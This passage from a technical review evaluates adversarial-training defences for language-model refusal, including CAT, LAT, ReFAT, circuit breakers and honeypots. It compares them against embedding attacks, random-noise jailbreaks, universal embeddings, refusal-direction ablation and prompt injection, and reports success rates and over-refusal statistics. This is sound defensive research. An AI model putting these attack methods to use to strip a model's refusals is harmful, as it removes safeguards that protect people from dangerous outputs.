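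Taking the worst of 2,000 answers also increases the effect of the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags one answer in 1,000 would produce at least one false success on about 86% of requests. The prompts don't have to contain the original request, so some could produce milder answers that are hard to classify. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same with different thresholds for the judge, with a second judge and with HarmBench's requests, so judging errors are unlikely to explain the whole result.

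The inpainting results are consistent with those from PAIR and PAP. Inpainting can replace the entire request with ordinary-looking text, which moves the prompt even further from the training examples than a paraphrase does. Its success rate fell when the researchers kept the opening of the prompt fixed, as suffix attacks do.

A defence can also train on these prompts. The paper cites later work by Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), who did this and substantially reduced the attack's success. Their training also improved robustness to several attacks that it didn't include. The approach is similar in principle to MixAT's use of paraphrases, but it uses a much wider range of text.

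### Prompt injection

The benefit of continuous training may not extend to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI agent reads. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried generating training attacks by optimising input embeddings. This was faster than searching over text, but they didn't find it effective. Instead, they had one language model write 240 candidate injections for each training example and another score them.

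Chen and colleagues' results also show that a test with fixed attacks can miss large differences in robustness. An earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, trains on simple injections that don't adapt to the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, only 1.8% of a fixed set of test injections succeeded against it, compared with 98.1% against the undefended model, but three adaptive attacks succeeded on between 84.6% and 95.1% of examples. Chen and colleagues trained their own model against optimised text and also used a new loss. Its result on the fixed set was almost the same, at 1.4%, but the three adaptive attacks, none of which was used in its training, succeeded on only 7.0% to 12.3% of examples.

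Continuous adversarial training may help less against prompt injection because injected instructions are often harmless. One training example, for instance, asks for an anagram of a common word. A chat model already tends to refuse harmful requests, and training with small perturbations can teach it to keep refusing them. It doesn't tend to refuse requests for anagrams, so training has to teach it whose instructions to follow.

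## Tests with embedding attacks within and beyond the training budget

CAT trains a model to refuse while an attacker shifts the embeddings of its prompt by at most ε. The most direct test is to run the same kind of attack at the trained ε and then at larger ones. Xhonneux and colleagues did this with their own models, but only at the trained ε and with no limit on the shift.

For the test at the training budget, Xhonneux and colleagues attacked each adversarially trained model with the ε used in its training, and the original models with an ε of 0.05. The adversarially trained models resisted better, even though some of them faced a larger attack than the originals did, with budgets as high as 0.3 according to the paper's appendix. When the researchers removed the ε limit, the attack's loss went to zero on every model, with or without adversarial training.

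The researchers wanted the unlimited attack to succeed. If the trained model's gradients were useless to an attacker, even an unlimited attack would get stuck at a high loss. Because it succeeds, the model's resistance to attacks within the training budget is less likely to come from gradient masking. The result also means that CAT gives no protection against an attacker who can set the embeddings to any values and search for long enough.

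The check doesn't fully rule out masking. An unlimited attack can succeed by following useful gradients outside the ball, even if the search inside the ball misses a perturbation that would break the model. The attack success rate at the training budget is therefore still a lower bound on what a better search could achieve at that budget.

Both tests also measure the loss on a chosen affirmative answer, not how often a judge found the output harmful. If the average loss per token is $L$ and the chosen text has $m$ tokens, the model produces that text with probability

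$$e^{-mL}$$

For a ten-token target, an average loss of 0.1 per token gives a 37% probability that the model produces the whole target, and a loss of 0.01 gives 90%. A loss near zero means the attacker gets the chosen words almost every time. A harmful answer may not follow them, and in the tests of circuit breakers described below it often didn't.

### Gradient masking in a small model

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) gives an example of how misleading a weak search can be. Elimadi trained GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) against CAT-style perturbations of its token embeddings. The loss measures how well the model predicts ordinary text, so the experiments involve no harmful requests.

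In an early attempt, the attacker used in training took only one step. Training made this one-step search ineffective but did not make the model robust. Under the one-step attack, the model's loss was 1.20, a probability of about 30% for each correct token. Under a ten-step attack, the loss was 24.70, a probability of about two in a hundred billion per token.

Elimadi then switched to ten steps in training and checked that the losses under a one-step and a ten-step attack differed by at most 0.10. Four of the six models trained this way passed.

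This casts some doubt on the one-step version of CAPO, which seemed about as robust as the ten-step version. Xhonneux and colleagues tested it only with GCG, which uses gradients to choose candidate tokens, so masked gradients could have lowered GCG's success rate too. A ten-step embedding attack on the one-step model would show whether this happened, but the paper doesn't report one.

### Training with a larger budget

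If CAT protects only up to its training ε, a developer could try training with a larger ε. Whether this works is unclear, because Xhonneux and colleagues report conflicting results for the seven versions of Gemma they trained with CAPO. In the main text, they report that a larger ε made the model more robust and less useful. In the appendix, they report the reverse. As ε rose to 0.1, GCG's loss fell from about 14.9 to nearly zero, which means the attack became much easier, while the MMLU score rose from zero.

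The two passages agree about CAPO's other setting, β. As β rose from 0 to 0.5, GCG's loss fell from 6.1 to 0.8 and the MMLU score rose from about 0.25 to 0.38. This is consistent with CAPO's target of $1/(2\beta)$, which requires a much stronger preference for refusing when β is small.

A reversed axis in the appendix would explain the conflict over ε, but the paper's main results don't quite fit the axis in either direction. The Gemma model in those results was trained with an ε of 0.1 and scored 37.5% on MMLU. If the axis is reversed, that model should have scored about zero. If the axis is correct as printed, GCG should have broken the model easily, but it succeeded only 17.5% of the time. The seven models may also have differed in β, which would make the effect of ε harder to isolate.

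Other evidence supports the main text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* proves an upper bound on risk that falls as the training ε grows, though only in a simplified model and for attacks on its input. Elimadi found the same pattern in experiments. The table covers the models for which loss on attacked text made up half of the training loss. The last column gives scores on a task in which the model must complete a range of years with a later year.

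| Training ε, relative to average embedding length | Rise in loss under a ten-step attack | Score on the year task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.642 | 0.671 |
| 0.05 | 0.494 | 0.559 |
| 0.075 | 0.413 | 0.500 |
| 0.10 | 0.362 | 0.442 |

Most of the gain in robustness came with the smallest budget. Doubling ε from 0.05 to 0.10 reduced the damage by about another quarter, and lowered performance on the year task about as much as the first 0.05 had. On a second task, choosing which of two names should end a sentence, every model stayed above 99%, so a developer who checked only that task would have missed the drop in performance on the year task.

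A developer can also strengthen the attack used in training by running it for more steps. Chen and colleagues tested this for prompt injection, applying the continuous perturbation in three different places. In all three cases, going from five attack steps to ten lowered the success rate of a fixed set of text injections. In one case it fell from 3.3% to 2.2%, but the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, dropped from 45.2% to 25.9%, and its score on grade-school mathematics dropped from 83.0% to 69.7%. Ordinary training on fixed text attacks had already lowered the success rate further, to 1.8%.

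Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, set the radius ε to infinity and limited the attack only by its number of steps. The perturbation is still bounded, since $T$ steps of length $s$ can't move an embedding further than $Ts$. They also removed CAT's loss cutoffs and used a KL penalty to protect usefulness.

Training Llama-3-8B with CAT without a norm limit barely changed its MMLU score (63.7%, against 63.8% for the original), but the share of XSTest's harmless requests it answered fell from 66.0% to 46.4%. GCG's success rate fell from 39% to 4% and PAIR's from 30% to 13%, but Inpainting, which uses a diffusion model to write whole prompts, still succeeded 88% of the time. So dropping the norm limit in training did not make the model robust to prompts far from the training data.

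Training on perturbed prompts from the diffusion model did help. The resulting method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), cut inpainting's success rate to 32%. At least one of five text attacks succeeded on 36% of requests, compared with 88% for CAT. The perturbations were still necessary, because the random-character attack Best-of-N succeeded 88% of the time without them and never with them. Hu and colleagues attacked their models only with text, so their results don't show how a model trained with no norm limit would do under an embedding attack of any size.

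### What a better search did to circuit breakers

Schwinn and Geisler re-evaluated circuit breakers on two models, and their intermediate steps show which changes reduced the originally reported robustness. The table gives attack success rates under the HarmBench judge, in percent.

| Unconstrained embedding attack | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 15.7 | 9.6 |
| New optimiser and starting point | 57.2 | 51.7 |
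| The same, with 20 answers judged per request | 100 | 100 |

Better search added about 42 percentage points on each model, and judging more answers added another 43 points on Mistral and 48 on Llama-3. About half of the total gain therefore came from a search that used no more compute than the original, and Schwinn and Geisler did no tuning to achieve it.

They changed the search for two reasons. The original optimiser was very sensitive to its step size, so they replaced it with one that uses only the sign of each gradient entry, as CAT does. Also, from the original starting point, the attack made the model produce the compliant opening it was optimised for, but the model then continued with meaningless repeated characters, which the judge reasonably counted as a failure. Someone who looked only at the success rate would have wrongly credited the defence for these failures.

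Luck in sampling may explain some of the gain from judging more answers, but the 20 answers also came from different stages of the search, so each was a response to a slightly different attack. The search can pass through an attack that works and then move on to one with a lower loss but a worse answer for the attacker, so judging only the final answer can miss a successful attack.

The same attack succeeded on every request against Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and an early Mistral-7B, none of which had circuit breakers, so we can't tell from the final row of the table whether circuit breakers made the attack any harder. We might have been able to tell from the middle row, but Schwinn and Geisler don't give single-answer results for the undefended models.

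They add that embedding attacks are a realistic threat mainly for open-weight models.

### Random noise instead of a search

An attacker with the weights may not need a search. Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, added random noise to the embeddings of the prompt, let the model answer, and tried again with fresh noise if it refused. They compared this with other attacks, using the 100 harmful requests in the JailbreakBench benchmark. The table gives the share of requests for which at least one of 20 answers was harmful, and the largest number of tries that any request needed.

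| Model | No attack (%) | Optimised extra embeddings (%) | Random noise (%) | Most tries needed with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 58 | 100 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13 | 95 | 93 | 160 |
| Phi-4-mini | 16 | 75 | 100 | 14 |
| GLM-4-9B | 56 | 88 | 100 | 8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 97 | 100 | 100 | 15 |
| Mistral-7B | 99 | 70 | 100 | 12 |

Without noise, at least one of 20 answers from Llama-3.1-8B was harmful for only 8% of requests. Adding noise raised this to 100%, with an average of fewer than two tries per request, so sampling alone doesn't explain the result. Two of the six models rarely refused even without noise, so the result means little for them.

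The optimised attack in the table probably needed better settings, as the original attack on circuit breakers did, so the table doesn't show that noise is a stronger attack than optimisation. Mistral-7B complied with 99% of requests without an attack but with only 70% when the attacker added optimised embeddings, which suggests the attack wasn't working properly. An attacker who can choose any vectors should be able to do at least as well as one who uses random vectors.

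The noise was often much larger than CAT's budgets. Its length ranged from 6% to 240% of the embeddings' length, depending on the model, while CAT's budgets range from 5% to 30%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the noise was about twice as long as the embeddings, or 40 times CAT's smallest budget.

Length alone exaggerates the difference, though, because random noise mostly points in directions that don't matter. Take the average embedding length as 1. Llama-3.1-8B's embeddings have 4,096 entries, so noise of length 2 typically has a component of only $2/64 \approx 0.03$ along any given direction. A CAT perturbation of 0.05 can put its full length in the worst direction. If a prompt has 20 tokens that all matter equally, and refusal depends on the embeddings linearly, the total shifts are

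$$20 \times 0.05 = 1 \quad \text{for CAT}, \qquad 0.03 \times \sqrt{20} \approx 0.14 \quad \text{for the noise}$$

The random shifts partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of tokens. On this simple account, a model that holds up against CAT's perturbations should also withstand the noise, even though it is 40 times longer. Real networks are far from linear at such distances, so the calculation can't replace a test. Dubey and colleagues didn't run one; all six of their models were ordinary releases with no added defence.

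They did measure how the share of harmful answers changes with the size of the noise. It rises to a peak and then falls as more of the output becomes nonsense. Noise can produce this fall because, in thousands of dimensions, noise of a given strength almost always has nearly the same length, so stronger noise almost never includes small perturbations. With an optimised attack, a similar fall would suggest that the search had failed, since a larger ball contains every perturbation in a smaller one.

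### Extra embeddings and models trained to fail harmlessly

An attacker can also leave the prompt's embeddings unchanged and add new ones next to them, with no limit on their values. Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) ran two such attacks in *Training with Honeypots*, on a defence that tries to change what a model produces when it fails to refuse. They trained models to prefer "honeypots", which look harmful to an automated judge but contain nothing usable, over answers that would help an attacker. Both kinds of answer still count as bad in training, and refusal remains the goal.

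They added honeypots to two defences: circuit breakers, and a threshold defence that trains the model until its loss on harmful answers exceeds a fixed value. They didn't test CAT or LAT.

One attack optimises extra embeddings separately for each request, 10 in its short version and 20 in its long one, to make the model begin its answer with a compliant phrase. The universal attack uses the same two extra embeddings for every request, optimised on thousands of complete harmful answers. Simko and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write jailbreak prompts and, optionally, the first few words of the answer. The table gives success rates under the HarmBench judge, in percent.

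| Model and defence | Embeddings per request | Universal embeddings | Adaptive text attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, none | 78.0 | 100.0 | 83.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, threshold | 53.8 | 91.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, threshold and honeypots | 29.3 | 95.0 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers | 48.8 | 80.0 | 38.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers and honeypots | 30.5 | 100.0 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 68.0 | 98.0 | 72.2 |
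| Qwen3-8B, threshold | 39.4 | 61.0 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, threshold and honeypots | 31.7 | 70.0 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, circuit breakers | 50.0 | 80.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, circuit breakers and honeypots | 14.6 | 63.0 | 53.2 |

Honeypots helped against the per-request attack in all four comparisons but made things worse against the universal attack in three of the four. Simko and colleagues chose the honeypot settings based on their performance under embedding attacks, so the results in the first column probably somewhat overstate the benefit. The universal results cover 41 requests, so each is worth about 2.4 points, but the rise from 80% to 100% on Llama-3 with circuit breakers is still a difference of eight requests.

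The universal attack was much stronger than the per-request attack, even though it had far fewer numbers to adjust. An attack's objective probably matters more than how many embeddings it controls. The universal attack optimises for the whole answer, while the per-request attack optimises only for a compliant opening, after which the model can still go back to refusing or drift into nonsense.

The per-request attack had no norm limit, yet it failed on 22% of requests against undefended Llama-3. By Schwinn and Geisler's reasoning, this suggests that the attack is weak, so its low success rates against defended models are partly due to poor search. On Qwen3-8B with the threshold defence, the text attack succeeded on 70.7% of requests and the per-request embedding attack on 39.4%. Simko and colleagues use embedding attacks to approximate the worst a text attacker could do, but here that approximation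 would have badly underestimated the risk from text attacks.

The choice of judge matters even more than usual here because honeypots are designed to fool judges. The per-request attack on Llama-3 with circuit breakers had a success rate of 12.2% according to StrongREJECT and 97.6% according to WildGuard, another automated judge. Simko and colleagues therefore used a stronger model to judge whether the answers gave practical help. By that measure, honeypots lowered the per-request attack's success rate in all four comparisons, for instance from 32.5% to 19.5% on Qwen3-8B with the threshold defence. They raised the universal attack's success rate in three of the four.

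### What an attack without limits can measure

The success of an unconstrained attack may have little to do with a model's safety, because an attacker who controls enough of the activations can dictate the output of an ordinary model, as the capacity results show. In the extreme case, the attacker could store a harmful answer in the embeddings and have the model repeat it, but the attacker would learn nothing new. Unconstrained tests also can't rank models if every model fails them.

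In these tests, the harmful details have to come from the model rather than the attack. The attack on circuit breakers and the per-request attack optimise for a short opening, and the universal embeddings are the same for every request, so they can't hold a separate answer to each. When these attacks produce usable instructions, they show that the model still has the harmful knowledge and that the attacker has got past its refusal, which is useful for the developer of an open-weight model to know.

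An unlimited attack says nothing about how far the attacker had to go, however. For each harmful request $x$, let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that produces a harmful answer. The best possible attack with budget $\varepsilon$ then has the success rate

$$S(\varepsilon) = \text{share of requests with } \varepsilon^*(x) \le \varepsilon$$

This curve can only rise as the attack budget grows. Xhonneux and colleagues' two tests show roughly that it is lower for trained models than for the originals at the training budget, and close to 100% when there is no limit. Suppose that the attacks that fail at the training budget all succeed at 1.1 times that budget on one model, but only at 20 times on another. Both models would do equally well on the published tests, but the second would have a large safety margin and the first almost none.

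Neither Xhonneux and colleagues nor the 2026 studies above plot this curve for a model trained with CAT or LAT, and no published example has turned up elsewhere. The closest is Dubey and colleagues' plot of harmful answers against noise, but it covers undefended models and random directions. The central question, whether robustness to embedding attacks fades gradually beyond the training budget or collapses just outside it, therefore has no direct experimental answer yet.

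Measuring the curve would take modest compute by the standards of this field, since embedding attacks need far less than GCG. The attack would have to be strong enough to use the whole budget at every size, and a judge would have to read the answers, because a low loss does not guarantee a harmful answer. Showing how much of the margin came from training would require running the same attacks on the original model at the same absolute sizes. Even then, each measured point would be a lower bound on $S(\varepsilon)$, since a better search might find a smaller perturbation.

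Robustness could also be measured by the effort an attack takes. Dubey and colleagues eventually reached 100% attack success on both GLM-4-9B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, but needed an average of 1.4 tries per request for the first and 9.0 for the second. That difference is real, but it amounts to seconds or minutes on a single processor, which would hardly deter anyone. Effort per request can also overstate the protection, because someone who has optimised a universal pair of embeddings can reuse it on new requests with almost no extra effort, and can publish it for others who have the same weights.

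## Tests that remove the refusal direction

An attacker who has the weights can also ablate the refusal direction instead of perturbing the embeddings. This direction is the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. The attack needs a few hundred prompts and no gradients. ReFAT trains a model to refuse even when this direction is removed. CAT and LAT train against other perturbations, so ablation tests whether their robustness generalises.

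### Text jailbreaks and the refusal direction

ReFAT is based on the idea that text jailbreaks succeed by suppressing the refusal direction. Yu and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, using prompts from GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a collection of human jailbreaks that had worked. They measured how each attack shifted the model's average activation and compared the shift with the reversed refusal direction. In all but the earliest layers, the cosine similarity was well above a chance baseline, obtained by splitting harmful and harmless prompts into two random groups.

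Similarity alone doesn't rule out other changes, since at a cosine of 0.5 only a quarter of the shift's squared length lies along the refusal direction. It also doesn't show that this part of the shift causes the jailbreak. Yu and colleagues provided better evidence by restoring the refusal component, which disabled most of the attacks. The models still worked normally with the component held in place, and their MMLU scores fell by at most 0.8 points.

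Yu and colleagues didn't check whether restoring some other direction would have had the same effect. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, ran that control on a version of Gemma-2-9B. FlipAttack, which disguises a request by changing its word order, succeeded against this model 82% of the time and reduced activation along the refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring the direction lowered the success rate to 0%, while a random vector of the same length left it at 80%. The difference is very large, though the test covered only one model and one attack.

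### ReFAT against the other defences

Yu and colleagues then tested each defence on 400 harmful requests, half from HarmBench and half from AdvBench, a similar collection. The table shows, as percentages, attack success rates averaged over three judges and the share of harmless XSTest requests that the models answered. The LAT model is the one Sheshadri and colleagues released, which exists only for Llama-3.

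| Model and training | No attack | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human jailbreaks | Ablation | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 10.4 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 53.3 | 97.2 |
| Refusal training | 4.9 | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 50.8 | 96.4 |
| R2D2 | 4.8 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 43.9 | 90.2 |
| CAT | 7.4 | 11.8 | 16.1 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 36.5 | 96.6 |
| LAT | 3.3 | 9.1 | 20.7 | 0.1 | 6.3 | 45.0 | 98.0 |
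| ReFAT | 7.6 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 10.4 | 97.6 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 41.1 | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 85.6 | 92.4 |
| Refusal training | 13.5 | 57.5 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 15.3 | 70.0 | 88.4 |
| R2D2 | 5.6 | 22.7 | 39.5 | 27.4 | 19.2 | 44.6 | 80.0 |
| CAT | 9.7 | 19.9 | 45.7 | 32.4 | 10.1 | 67.2 | 83.6 |
| ReFAT | 5.8 | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 6.5 | 21.1 | 88.4 |
| Gemma-7B, original | 28.7 | 61.4 | 38.4 | 13.0 | 26.2 | 92.8 | 89.2 |
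| Refusal training | 5.1 | 54.7 | 29.5 | 11.8 | 9.9 | 44.2 | 88.4 |
| CAT | 4.4 | 14.9 | 14.8 | 9.1 | 9.4 | 64.4 | 87.9 |
| ReFAT | 5.2 | 11.6 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 18.8 | 88.7 |

ReFAT has by far the lowest attack success rate under ablation on all three models. On Llama-3, ablation raises the rate by only 2.8 points over no attack. But ReFAT is the only method trained on this attack. An embedding attack or a gradient search over activations would be an equally demanding test for ReFAT, but Yu and colleagues didn't run either. They also tuned ReFAT's settings but kept the published ones for CAT and R2D2, after finding that small changes often made those methods much worse.

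The text attacks give a fairer comparison, since only R2D2 trained on adversarial text. ReFAT's lead is smaller on these attacks, and on Llama-3, LAT did better than ReFAT against GCG and AutoDAN. ReFAT did best against PAIR on every model, and on Mistral, PAIR succeeded half as often against ReFAT as against CAT. This may be because CAT is weak against rewording, while ReFAT trains by removing a direction inside the model, which doesn't depend on the exact words of the request.

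CAT's results on Gemma show that robustness to text attacks doesn't guarantee robustness to ablation. CAT cut GCG's success rate from 61.4% to 14.9%, but ablation still succeeded 64.4% of the time, 20 percentage points higher than after ordinary refusal training. CAT may have trained the model to keep its refusal direction active when the prompt is perturbed, but not to refuse without that direction.

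Yu and colleagues also found that many of the GCG prompts that still broke the ReFAT model pushed it into another language or register. It answered one prompt in Italian and another in very colloquial English. ReFAT had computed its refusal direction from ordinary English instructions, and Yu and colleagues suggest using more varied ones. They give only a couple of examples, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining success rate these shifts explain.

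### Mean differences and optimised directions

Coalson and Hong ran a similar test on four models but got very different results for CAT. They couldn't reliably reproduce ReFAT's published results, so they tested a closely related method, DeepRefusal, instead. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed DeepRefusal to remove the refusal direction at random layers and token positions during training, including positions in the answer. They compute the direction once, before training starts. When they tried updating it as the model changed, as ReFAT does, the direction became unstable and often no longer controlled refusal.

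Coalson and Hong ran two separate attacks on each model, each removing a different direction. One removed the usual difference of means. The other removed a direction found by gradient search, chosen so that removing it stops the model from refusing and adding it makes the model refuse. Each table cell gives the success rate, in percent, with the mean difference and then with the optimised direction.

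| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 / 63.5 | 92.0 / 93.0 | 91.0 / 93.0 | 60.0 / 44.0 |
| Refusing after a harmful opening | 1.0 / 6.5 | 2.0 / 16.0 | 1.5 / 4.5 | 42.5 / 22.5 |
| CAT | 0.0 / 3.5 | 0.0 / 13.5 | 0.5 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 25.0 |
| Targeted LAT | 7.0 / 3.0 | 51.5 / 23.5 | 56.5 / 37.0 | 0.0 / 0.5 |
| DeepRefusal | 1.0 / 2.5 | 16.0 / 37.5 | 0.0 / 22.0 | 9.0 / 6.5 |
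| Coalson and Hong's method | 1.5 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 17.0 | 0.0 / 1.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

In Coalson and Hong's tests on Llama-3, removing the mean difference never worked against CAT, although Yu and colleagues had measured a 36.5% success rate. Coalson and Hong's CAT model answered only 18% of harmless XSTest requests, compared with 96.6% for Yu and colleagues' model. A model that refuses so readily may keep refusing harmful requests even after losing much of its refusal signal. But over-refusal can't be the whole explanation, because CAT on Gemma-2-9B answered 72% of the harmless requests and also withstood the removal of the mean difference. Removing the optimised direction still worked against that model 25% of the time.

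The two papers' results for LAT are closer, at 45.0% and 51.5% on Llama-3. But LAT's results depend heavily on the model. It was the weakest defence on Gemma-2-2B and nearly perfect on Gemma-2-9B.

The optimised direction made the most difference against DeepRefusal, raising the attack's success rate from 16.0% to 37.5% on Llama-3 and from 0% to 22% on Gemma-2-2B. Training against a mean difference therefore leaves other single directions that an attacker can remove. But the search for these directions is unreliable. Against LAT on Llama-3, it achieved less than half the success rate of the mean difference, so a low figure may only mean that the attack missed a better direction.

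### Directions borrowed from another model

An attacker can also take the direction from a different model. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, tried this on Llama-2-7B and two versions of it that they trained with the untargeted method of Casper and colleagues. They trained one version with perturbed embeddings and the other with perturbed activations at layer 4. They computed each direction at layer 14 and removed it at every layer. The table gives the percentage of 520 harmful requests that each model still refused, so higher is better.

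| Model | Its own direction | The original model's direction | The LAT model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4 | 20.4 | 10.8 |
| Embedding-space training | 38.1 | 24.0 | 13.7 |
| LAT | 16.9 | 25.8 | 16.9 |

Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT makes a model more vulnerable to removal of its own direction. The evidence for that is weak. The LAT model and the original differ by 3.5 points, with standard errors of 1.6 and 1.8. Treating the two samples as independent, the standard error of the difference is

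$$\sqrt{1.64^2 + 1.77^2} \approx 2.4$$

so the gap is only about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. A paired comparison over the same 520 requests might be more precise, but the paper doesn't report one. Embedding-space training beats the original by more than six standard errors.

Even that large advantage mostly disappears when the attacker uses a direction taken from another model. The LAT model's direction cuts the embedding-trained model's refusal rate from 38.1% to 13.7%, so that model's apparent robustness came largely from its own direction being a poor one. The LAT direction also works better against the original model than the original's own direction does, by about four standard errors. If the attacker can choose the best direction in the table for each model, LAT is the most robust of the three, with a refusal rate of 16.9%, though its lead over embedding-space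 training is again only about 1.5 standard errors.

Borrowing probably works so well because all three models started from the same weights, and their activations still represent roughly the same things. A developer who releases a defended version of a public model faces the same situation, since anyone can download the original and train other variants of it.

Refusal rates also don't measure how many answers were harmful. When Abbas and colleagues removed directions computed at layers 2 to 4 from the LAT model, it often gave invalid responses, which are neither refusals nor useful answers. The direction computed at layer 14 was still the most effective one to remove for all three models.

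To see how LAT changed the way the model represents refusal, Abbas and colleagues subtracted harmless activations from harmful ones, pair by pair, and used singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the directions along which the differences varied most. The first direction accounted for 49.4% of the variance in the original model, 43.8% after embedding-space training and about 54% after LAT. The second accounted for about 5% in the first two models and 20% after LAT.

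Abbas and colleagues first described this as a more distributed representation of refusal, because LAT uses two directions where the other models mainly use one. In the paper they call it more concentrated, because the top two directions together explain about 74% of the variance. Both descriptions fit the numbers. Concentration can also be measured by the stable rank, which is the total variance divided by the variance along the largest direction. If the shares are of squared singular values, as usual, the stable rank is $1/0.494 \approx 2.0$ for the original model, 2.3 after embedding-space training and just over 1.8 after LAT, so LAT is slightly more concentrated by this measure.

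When each model's own refusal direction is removed, the models' refusal rates rank in the same order as their stable ranks, but three models are too few to establish a relationship. The variance along a direction also doesn't show whether the model uses that direction to refuse. Removing the LAT model's first and second directions together would test whether it also uses the second, but the paper doesn't include this attack.

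*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) gives a reason to expect a relationship. In its case study of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, repetitive refusal openings were associated with low-dimensional gradients and refusal features. Fine-tuning on varied openings could raise the stable rank of the gradients and activation changes, and it made refusal harder to ablate. CAT trains on a single refusal sentence, so varying that sentence might be an easy way to strengthen CAT.

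### Removing only part of the direction in training

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, suspected that ReFAT removes too much. Their method, LATPC, computes the difference in activations between paired harmful and harmless prompts. During training, its attack subtracts only the entries of that difference that vary least from pair to pair. An entry that differs by about 2 in every pair stays in the attack, while one that averages 2 but ranges from −5 to 9 may drop out. At run time, a calibration step shifts the activations of requests that look harmful but aren't, to reduce needless refusals.

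Yi and colleagues tested the defended models only with text attacks, so their results don't show whether LATPC withstands ablation. The results do provide another test of ReFAT and LAT. The table gives the attack success rates, in percent, on Llama-3-8B for PAIR and for the adaptive attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues. The last column gives the share of 130 harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model refused.

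| Training | PAIR, HarmBench | Adaptive, HarmBench | Adaptive, AdvBench | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4 | 91.8 | 76.0 | 10.0 |
| Untargeted LAT | 39.0 | 85.5 | 77.0 | 37.2 |
| Targeted LAT | 11.3 | 12.9 | 67.0 | 44.6 |
| ReFAT | 23.9 | 88.1 | 65.0 | 29.2 |
| LATPC | 17.0 | 13.8 | 63.0 | 26.2 |

LATPC's large advantage over ReFAT under the adaptive attack almost vanishes on AdvBench, where the rates are 63% and 65%. On HarmBench, most of it came from the calibration step. Without calibration, the attack succeeded against LATPC 67.9% of the time. That is strange, because calibration is supposed to make the model refuse less. On Mistral-7B it had the expected side effect and raised the attack's success rate from 10.7% to 26.4%. (The paper is also inconsistent about needless refusals on Llama-3, with 26.2% in one table and 36.2% in another.)

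ReFAT did much worse in these tests than in the original ones. On Mistral-7B, it reduced PAIR's success rate only from 85.5% to 72.3%, whereas Yu and colleagues had measured a fall from 69.7% to 21.8%. On Qwen2-7B, the rate fell only from 84.2% to 81.1%. Together with Coalson and Hong's difficulty in reproducing ReFAT, these results suggest that its published robustness depends on details of the training.

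### Removing several directions

Refusal can involve several directions and still fail when an attacker removes one. Suppose a harmful request produces a signal of 2 along each of two directions. If the model refuses when the sum exceeds 3, removing either direction leaves 2 and the model complies. If it refuses when either signal exceeds 1, the attacker has to remove both. Coalson and Hong argue that ordinary models behave like the first case. Researchers have found many refusal directions in these models, yet removing one is often enough to make them comply.

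Their own defence tries to produce the second case. In each of ten rounds, it finds a new refusal direction, removes it along with all the earlier ones, and trains the model to refuse anyway. On Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions at once raised the attack success rate only from 0% to 1%. Training on the whole set was essential, because the rate rose to 97% in a variant that removed only the newest direction in each round. But an attack using one newly optimised direction still succeeded against the finished model 17% of the time, so a test that reuses the directions from training can badly overstate robustness.

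In *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?*, Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein (2026) applied this kind of test to their own implementation of ReFAT on Llama-3.2-1B. They computed a mean difference on the trained model, removed it, reran the prompts, computed a new difference from the altered activations, and repeated this up to 20 times. The table gives the percentage of the 500 harmful and of the 500 harmless prompts that the models refused.

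| Directions removed | Harmful, original | Harmful, ReFAT | Harmless, original | Harmless, ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 98.0 | 13.2 | 28.6 |
| 1 | 32.0 | 96.2 | 4.8 | 29.4 |
| 4 | 12.2 | 39.2 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 9.0 | 20.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| 20 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 2.6 | 0.2 |

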